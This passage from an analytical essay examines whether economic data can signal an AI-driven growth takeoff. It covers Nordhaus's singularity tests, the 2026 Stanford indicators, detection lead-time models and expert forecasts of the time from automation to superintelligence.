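If the elasticity is below 1, α falls towards zero as computers multiply, and output per person eventually stops growing. If it is 1, α stays the same and growth settles at a steady rate. With a fixed workforce, a capital share of one-third and computers that improve by 10 percent a year, that rate is 5 percent. If the elasticity is above 1, α rises towards 1 and output becomes proportional to A · K. Each unit of capital then produces more every year, some of the extra output becomes new capital, and the growth rate increases without limit.

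Nordhaus simulated the last case with an elasticity of 1.25, a fixed workforce and computers improving by 10 percent a year. Growth "goes off the charts" after about 70 years. Workers' share of income falls towards zero, but by year 80 their wages are growing by 200 percent a year.

Strictly speaking, this economy never reaches a singularity, because its output is still finite at every date.

A more important limitation is that h never changes. *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, notes that growth in the model accelerates even though the rate of innovation is constant. Computers replace workers but never speed up the research that makes better computers. The model leaves out the software loop, so a takeoff that began in AI research could come much sooner than Nordhaus's 70 years.

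Nordhaus also considered whether consumers might speed up growth by spending a growing share of their money on fast-improving goods, the reverse of Baumol's cost disease. This couldn't cause a singularity, because the economy would grow only as fast as its fastest-improving industry. He checked 89 kinds of American consumer spending since 1929 and found a slight shift toward slower-improving goods, which lowered growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

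### The six tests

Nordhaus counted growth above 20 percent a year as a singularity in his tests. In his simulation, growth passes that level when capital's share of income passes 80 percent. The table gives the tests and results from the 2017 version. The published version has the same six tests, as listed in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026).

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What American data showed | Result |
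|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | About 1, with no reliable way to tell which side | Ambiguous |
| Rising productivity growth | A peak in the 1950s, and 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
| Rising capital share of income | Up by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Weakly positive |
| Capital rising ever faster relative to output | A slow fall since 1960 | Negative |
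| Information capital becoming a larger share of all capital | A slow rise since 1960 | Weakly positive |
| Hidden productivity gains showing up outside the IT industries | No broad rise up to 2014 | Negative |

The first test matters most, because growth in the model accelerates only if the elasticity is above 1. It is also the least informative. Nordhaus found some evidence that information capital replaces other inputs more easily than capital in general does, though this may not hold for computing equipment since 2000. *Failed Singularity Model* reports that the best estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour are below 1, which would rule out acceleration in this model.

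The capital share is the most suggestive of the positive results. If it kept rising at the rate seen since 2000, it would reach 80 percent around 2100, give or take 20 years. But Nordhaus counted all income other than employees' pay as capital income, including rents, depreciation and the earnings of the self-employed. Part of the rise may come from housing or measurement errors rather than from machines replacing people.

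Information capital is even further from the level that would signal a takeoff. In the 2015 version's figures, information equipment and intellectual property rose from 4.6 percent of private capital in 1960 to 10.1 percent in 2012, with most of the rise before 1990. The share made up of computers fell from 0.7 percent to 0.5 percent between 1990 and 2012, because computer prices fell faster than firms bought more computers.

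The sixth test addresses the argument by Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, that official figures were missing an explosion of productivity in Silicon Valley. If better software helped an airline fill its planes, for example, the gain would appear in the airline's productivity even if statisticians had undervalued the software. Nordhaus found no broad gains of this kind. In the 2015 version he also calculated the most productivity growth that statisticians could be missing in what consumers buy. IT was about 2.5 percent of GDP, and he supposed that its productivity was growing 10 percentage points a year faster than the figures showed. He gave the effect on the whole economy as 0.025 points a year, but the correct product is 0.25 points, which is still far too little to hide a takeoff.

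The 2015 version had two other tests in place of the first and last. One was whether capital goods were becoming cheaper relative to wages at an increasing rate. The other was whether wages were growing faster. Both were negative. Real wages, for instance, grew by 2.0 percent a year in the 1990s and by 1.1 percent a year from 2000 to 2013. People still sometimes discuss the old list as if it were the current one, as in the forum thread *Are we approaching the singularity?*

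Nordhaus concluded from both lists that the two positive trends would take about a century or more to reach singular levels. This date is much less well supported than the finding that nothing had accelerated so far, because it extends trends at their past pace, while the model implies that the pace would change. Nordhaus calls such projections primitive. The introduction to the 2021 article, reprinted in *Professor Nordhaus* (2024), describes the conclusion as tentative and presents the tests as a source of early warnings.

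One commenter in the forum thread argued that the slow record should count for more than that, because periods of acceleration tend to follow other periods of acceleration. He thought about 40 years of relative stagnation should push back the expected date by at least 20 to 40 years. His argument is reasonable if a takeoff has to grow out of the economy as a whole, but much weaker if a takeoff would start with AI research, which has not been stagnating.

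### The indicators in 2026

Stanford Digital Economy Lab now keeps a running version of these tests. It dropped three of Nordhaus's six and added others, such as interest rates and energy use, which makes 12 indicators in all. For each one, the lab calculates how far the figure might have wandered from its 2010 level by chance. A reading above 95 percent of those possibilities counts as strong evidence of a transformation, and one above 80 percent counts as mild evidence. These were the results on 1 July 2026:

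| Evidence | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; information equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and research; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, labour productivity, total productivity and energy use; two measures of capital's share along the supply chain |
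| Contradictory | None |

The lab sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". If nothing had changed since 2010, chance alone would put two or three of the 12 indicators in the top two rows, and six are there. But both strong indicators continue upward trends that began long before today's AI. The lab deliberately counts a persistent trend as evidence, so a "strong" rating doesn't mean that an indicator has sped up. Investment in computing also has a precedent, since information equipment has only recovered the share of business equipment that it had in the early 2000s, and no takeoff followed then.

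The supply-chain measures are probably the best indicator of an industrial explosion. They estimate the share of spending on a product that ultimately goes to capital rather than to workers, counting every supplier. A figure of 100 percent would mean that machines could make the product, and everything needed to make it, without paid labor. For electronics, the figure is flat or falling slightly. The highest figure for any industry is below the peak it reached earlier this century. Factories therefore don't seem to be getting closer to reproducing themselves, regardless of what AI is doing inside software companies.

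Surveys of AI use are harder to interpret. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* reports that some surveys show the share of Americans using generative AI at work rising towards 50 percent, while another shows a decline. American firms lead firms in other countries in adopting AI but expect to use it little more than they do now, while British, German and Australian firms expect to use it more. A firm also counts as a user whether it has automated its accounts department or only lets staff draft emails with a chatbot.

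Evidence about jobs is also mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen behind in employment, but Wu's September findings for graduates conflict with theirs. Even a large gap would be easy to explain without a takeoff. For example, a law firm whose software drafts routine contracts may hire fewer beginners while keeping its experienced lawyers.

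The next table compares what gradual automation would probably do to each indicator with what would happen as a takeoff spread through the economy.

| Indicator | Gradual automation | A takeoff spreading through the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | Stays near 1–2% a year or rises by a point or two | Rises year after year, past anything on record |
| Capital's share of income | Drifts upwards and may level off | Climbs towards 100% |
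| Investment in computing | Surges, then settles | Takes an ever larger share of investment, along with power supply |
| Firms' use of AI | Spreads to most firms, for some tasks | Firms hand over whole jobs and departments |
| Unemployment | Changes little, as workers find other jobs | Stays low until late, then may rise and stay high |
| Young workers in exposed jobs | Fall behind in a few occupations | The gap spreads to experienced workers and other occupations |

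Unemployment is the least certain indicator, because a takeoff could produce either full employment or mass unemployment, depending on which workers machines can replace. In Nordhaus's basic model, everyone keeps working and wages soar. In another version, machines can replace unskilled workers completely but skilled workers only partly, so unskilled wages fall along with the price of machines. If public support gives people a better alternative to such low pay, nearly all unskilled workers end up unemployed while skilled wages rise rapidly.

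### A fast sector in a slow economy

An intelligence explosion could begin inside a few companies before any of these figures changed. National accounts weight each industry by what people pay for its products, and a company can greatly improve its internal models before it sells anything better. If an explosion took only months, as Eth and Davidson think it might, it could be over after two or three quarterly GDP reports.

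Even if AI companies sold everything they made, fast growth in a small part of the economy would be hard to notice. Suppose AI makes up 0.2 percent of the economy and doubles every year, while everything else grows by 2 percent a year.

| Year | AI's share of the economy at the end of the year | Growth of the whole economy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 2.2% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 2.4% |
| 4 | 2.9% | 3.5% |
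| 6 | 10% | 7.4% |
| 8 | 30% | 20% |
| 9 | 46% | 32% |

For the first four years, total growth looks like that of an ordinary economy growing strongly. It passes Nordhaus's 20 percent threshold only around year eight, when AI is already nearly a third of the economy.

The same example also supports the reply to this objection, because AI's share has risen about fourteenfold by year four, and anyone looking at the right industry would see that. An explosion that spreads through production requires spending on chips, electricity, buildings and machines, and its owners have to receive the income. Nordhaus expected the signals to come early enough for people to think about how to organise such a society. This reply works well for an industrial explosion, which needs years of construction, but is weak for a software explosion in data centres that already exist.

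Interest rates might give an earlier warning than most statistics because they depend partly on expectations. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them more. The Stanford lab therefore looks for rising real rates, which are somewhat high, but not decisively so. Nordhaus predicted that rates would instead fall to zero as capital became abundant, but his own equation supports the lab's view. It makes output proportional to A · K, so an extra unit of capital produces A times a constant, and A keeps rising. However, high rates can have many other causes, and investors who don't believe in a takeoff won't demand higher returns because of one.

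Calm statistics are therefore good evidence that no takeoff is well under way in the wider economy, but weak evidence about whether one will start soon. Suppose calm statistics are 95 percent likely if no takeoff comes within ten years, and 80 percent likely if one does. Seeing them would lower the estimated chance of one from 10 percent to only about 8.6 percent. Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, evidently doesn't find them reassuring. Twelve days after the lab's July update, he and others published a statement, which sixteen Nobel laureates joined. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), the statement warned that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster.

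### How early anyone could tell

Better data would give an earlier warning, but only up to a point. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) calculated how soon an ideal observer could tell an intelligence explosion from steady exponential growth. They also describe a false alarm from 1960, when three researchers fitted an accelerating curve to two thousand years of world population and dated the singularity to 13 November 2026.

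Ord showed that any such test has to assume a growth equation. Li and colleagues use the one for the software loop, but they break progress into separate ideas that arrive at random times, each improving AI by the same percentage. The average wait for the next idea stays constant in steady growth but gets shorter with each idea in an explosion. The observer sees every idea arrive and must decide which process is producing them, with at most a 5 percent chance of error whichever it is.

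In one example, the quality of AI software initially doubles about every 4.5 months, and λ−β is 0.39. If progress were perfectly smooth, the explosion would come after 16.7 months. The warning time depends heavily on the size of individual ideas.

| Improvement from each idea | Ideas needed | Average months before the observer can decide | Total improvement by then | Average months left (90% range) |
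|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 | 3.6-fold | 10.1 (9.4–10.8) |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 | 17-fold | 5.6 (4.4–6.9) |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 | 512-fold | 1.7 (0.9–2.8) |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 | 100,000-fold | 0.3 (0.1–0.6) |

An observer gets an earlier warning from many small ideas than from a few large ones. If ideas are half the size, the observer needs about 1.6 times as many, but they arrive twice as often, so the observer can decide about a fifth sooner. With tenfold ideas, the observer can decide only about a week before the explosion.

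A real observer would do worse than the one Li and colleagues describe, who knows the starting rate of progress, how strong any acceleration would be, and that it would have begun at the start of the record. If the starting rate were unknown, the observer would probably need about 1.6 times as many ideas, though Li and colleagues have not proved this. If the acceleration might be arbitrarily weak, no fixed number of ideas would be enough.

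Ideas are also hard to count. Li and colleagues mention that OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts on 6 October 2026 and that three had been removed a day later because of a sign error. An economist relying on national accounts would have even less information, because 16.7 months contain only five full quarters and each figure would cover the whole economy.

Li and colleagues stress that these are illustrations, not forecasts, and their model leaves out limits on computing power and data. They also calculate how early people would have to start preparing, assuming that each idea doubles AI's quality and that a response takes 12 months to put in place. To have a 95 percent chance of finishing before the explosion, people would have to start while the average doubling still takes at least 5.6 months. In the example it takes 4.5 months at the outset, so even starting then would give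 them less than a 95 percent chance.

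## How long forecasters expect between automation and takeoff

Judging whether the automation of some kind of work means a takeoff is near requires an estimate of the years between the two. Many forecasts give a date for some form of automation but don't estimate this gap, and the forms differ so much that the dates are hard to compare.

### Davidson's three years

In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson estimated how long it would take to get from AI that could do 20 percent of people's cognitive work, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of it. His central estimate was about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within another year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*.

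In his framework, AI becomes steadily more capable as developers train it with more computing power and better algorithms, which together make up "effective compute." The length of the takeoff therefore depends on how much more effective compute AI needs to go from doing 20 percent of the work to doing all of it, and on how fast effective compute grows. For illustration, if AI needs 1,000 times as much and the supply grows tenfold a year, the takeoff lasts three years. If AI needs 100,000 times as much, it lasts five. But if AI's help with research raises growth to a hundredfold a year, closing the larger gap takes two and a half years. The size of the gap is very uncertain because it depends on AI that nobody has built yet. Epoch AI programmed the model, ran its simulations and put it online as *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, where people can try their own numbers.

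Davidson's three years start when AI passes the 20 percent mark, so they would end in 2029 if that happened in 2026, or in 2039 if it happened in 2036. It is hard to tell when AI passes the mark, because it depends on what AI could do, not what employers use it for. In 2023 Davidson thought AI was not close. AI models now succeed at most of the short text tasks that Mertens and colleagues tested, but only to a minimal standard, so people could reasonably disagree about whether AI has passed 20 percent since then. Jones and Tonetti's estimate that machines already did four-fifths of American business tasks doesn't settle the question, because Davidson starts from the work people still do.

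Epoch AI's own model, *GATE* (2025), includes more of the economy. It combines a model of AI development based on computing power, a model of how AI takes over tasks, and a growth model in which investment responds to the returns from AI. It also includes adjustment costs, which make building up capital quickly more expensive than building it up slowly. For example, a country that wanted ten times as many chip factories next year would have to pay more than this year's price for them. These costs lengthen a takeoff. Epoch AI designed GATE to explore a wide range of scenarios, and the number of years it gives depends on the assumptions a user chooses.

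### From automated coder to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, revises its forecasts every few months. It divides the route to superintelligence into milestones.

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | A leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI |
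| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence | AI is much better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks |

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes the automated coder as full automation of coding, but its definition requires less. A company might prefer AI to its engineers and still get better software by keeping both.

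In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead estimate when the automated coder will arrive from METR's time horizons, from AI companies' revenue, and from how much AI speeds up the companies' programmers. They trust the last method most. Kokotajlo's median guesses are that AI makes programmers 2 times as fast today, that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) doubles every five months, and that the automated coder arrives when AI makes them 20 times as fast. The gain would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

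The answer depends heavily on today's speed-up, which nobody has measured well. Kokotajlo regards 1.04 as something like a lower bound. Starting from that value, the same calculation gives 44 months instead of 21.

All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. But the authors chose many of the inputs by judgement, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that they may have subconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed their existing views.

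The revised model also allows for the time it takes to train a new system before a software improvement can help, which makes a very fast takeoff from the automated coder to much more capable AI less likely. Eli Lifland shortened his own forecast of this gap because the model leaves out how AI could help design and make chips and run the rest of the economy. For the same reason, Brendan Halstead thinks the step from automated coder to top-expert-dominating AI is quite unlikely to take more than five years. He capped it at two years in a quarter of his simulations, five in another quarter and ten in a third. He also set a minimum of six months in a quarter of the simulations, to allow for delays that a simplified mathematical model might miss.

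These forecasts assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, but even so, their dates have moved a lot. The December 2025 model put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model had. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because METR's time horizons were growing faster than expected. In August the group judged that the world was moving at 70 to 90 percent of the speed in AI 2027.

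Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their minds again after METR's assessment of Anthropic. On 10 November, they calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that if METR is right, the speed-up due to AI is five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

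The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of this change but not its size. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50 percent, "but not so far under". If nobody slows down, he would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028. He also wonders why people needed METR to confirm what the companies had been saying about themselves for months.

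In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that such forecasts are badly wrong because OpenAI's and Google's records of real work show AI completing much shorter tasks than benchmarks suggest. Inside OpenAI, the length of task that AI could complete 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than AI 2027 or an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. If he is right, the November forecast is probably too early, since METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks.

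### Every task and every occupation

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. It asks some researchers when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks others when people could build machines to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The dates below are the years by which each milestone has a 50 percent chance of being reached, according to the combined answers.

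| Year of survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

AI Impacts published the latest round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, but the researchers answered in December 2024, before Claude Code existed. AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses and received replies from about 10 percent, according to Portfolio's Hungarian news article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The survey probably reached too few people at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences it draws on. In Field and colleagues' interviews, people at these companies were less sceptical of explosive growth. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting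 and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a possible bias in the other direction, because such surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about AI's potential.

The gap between the two columns is strange. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. The date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks, and if anything earlier, since some tasks aren't part of any occupation. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) describes the two questions in the 2016 survey as logically equivalent, yet *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports answers of 45 years for tasks and 122 for occupations.

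Different people answered the two questions, so the gap doesn't mean that any respondent gave inconsistent answers. But random differences between the groups are unlikely to explain a large gap in the same direction in all four surveys. In *AI Impacts Survey*, which discusses the 2023 results, Mowshowitz suggests that some respondents may expect people to keep AI out of at least one job. That would explain a later date for actual use, but the question was only about feasibility. Perhaps people picture all of a surgeon's or schoolteacher's work when they read "occupation", but something small and well defined when they read "task". AI Impacts says it doesn't know why the gap is so large, and that the definitions and wording may each account for part of it.

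One response is to treat both questions as being about the same event. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pools the 2023 answers this way and gets a 20 percent chance by 2048, 50 percent by 2073 and 80 percent by 2103. It also finds that people have reported the date for tasks far more widely than the date for occupations. The claim that AI researchers expect machines to do everything by the 2040s therefore reflects only the earlier of the two dates.

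In the latest survey, the expected date of full automation shifts by 56 years depending on how the question is worded. This is a serious problem for any argument that full automation is near if it treats "automation" as one recognisable event. The dates are also for automation itself, and a takeoff could come before or after it. "Every task" includes AI research, so a software takeoff could begin well before machines could do everything, as Karnofsky's expectation that research AI comes early would suggest. If machines had already taken over every task, the remaining uncertainty would be about what came next. On Davidson's central estimate, significantly superhuman AI would follow the automation of all cognitive work within a year.

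### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with strong records in general forecasting) and members of the public. From 20 April to 11 May 2026, it asked them how likely it was that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and when that would happen if it did. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert and the median superforecaster both put the chance at 80 percent. If it happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The median superforecaster expects it in 2047.

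The 2050 date leaves out the 20 percent chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. If that is included, AGI has an even chance of arriving by roughly the late 2050s.

The institute's definition of AGI requires an AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The AI may cost up to five times as much as a person. At that cost, most workers would keep their jobs, so AGI would not amount to full automation. AI Impacts' question about tasks sets a harder standard in most respects, since it covers physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people, yet its respondents gave an earlier date. The institute's respondents also had to allow time for a majority of the panel to agree, which may partly explain their later date, but the comparison is another reason not to read much into a single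 date.

The panel may also be too cautious about the near term. Its median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80 percent reliability on METR's tests. Before the survey closed, METR had already reported 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, with more than seven months of the year left.

The institute asked experts how AI's effect on society by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies, rather than asking about economic growth. On average, they gave a 35 percent chance to an effect like electricity's, 24 percent to one like agriculture's, and 11 percent to one comparable to the rise of humans. These categories aren't growth rates, but they differ greatly in the growth associated with them. Electricity came without explosive growth, while farming brought one of Hanson's two great jumps in the growth rate, though over a far longer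 period.

Experts gave about a 35 percent chance that AI would have an effect at least as large as agriculture's by 2040, but the median expert's answers imply only about a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039. One figure is an average and the other comes from medians, so they aren't strictly comparable. If the difference is real, though, some experts think AI could transform society before it meets the institute's definition of AGI.

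### Forecasts that already assume the feedback

The AI Futures Project's model includes the software loop, so the gap it gives between an automated coder and superintelligence depends heavily on the assumed returns to software research. Davidson's model also lets AI speed up the research that improves it, and GATE links AI progress to investment and growth. These models can show how long a takeoff might last if their assumptions are right. But they aren't independent evidence that the feedback is strong, so citing a short takeoff from them as proof of strong feedback is circular.

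The forecast date of the automated coder depends less on this assumption, since the simplest version of the forecast only extends a trend in how much AI helps programmers. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic is better evidence about feedback because it starts from what has already happened. Tadepalli also estimates the feedback from data, but his result doesn't include a date.

Surveys have no growth equation built in, so they are more independent. But respondents have read many of the same arguments, and a researcher who gives an early date may already be counting on AI to speed up its own development.

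In a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, forecasters estimated the chance that, in the next few years, AI would make as much progress in two years as it made in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20 percent among experts in AI forecasting and 8 percent among superforecasters. The estimate rose to 18 percent in scenarios where AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. This is presumably the superforecasters' estimate, since the experts' was already higher.

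A rise from 8 to 18 percent implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.5. These forecasters would therefore treat AI that can do a month of research as moderate evidence for a tripling of the pace of progress, but they would still think a tripling unlikely.
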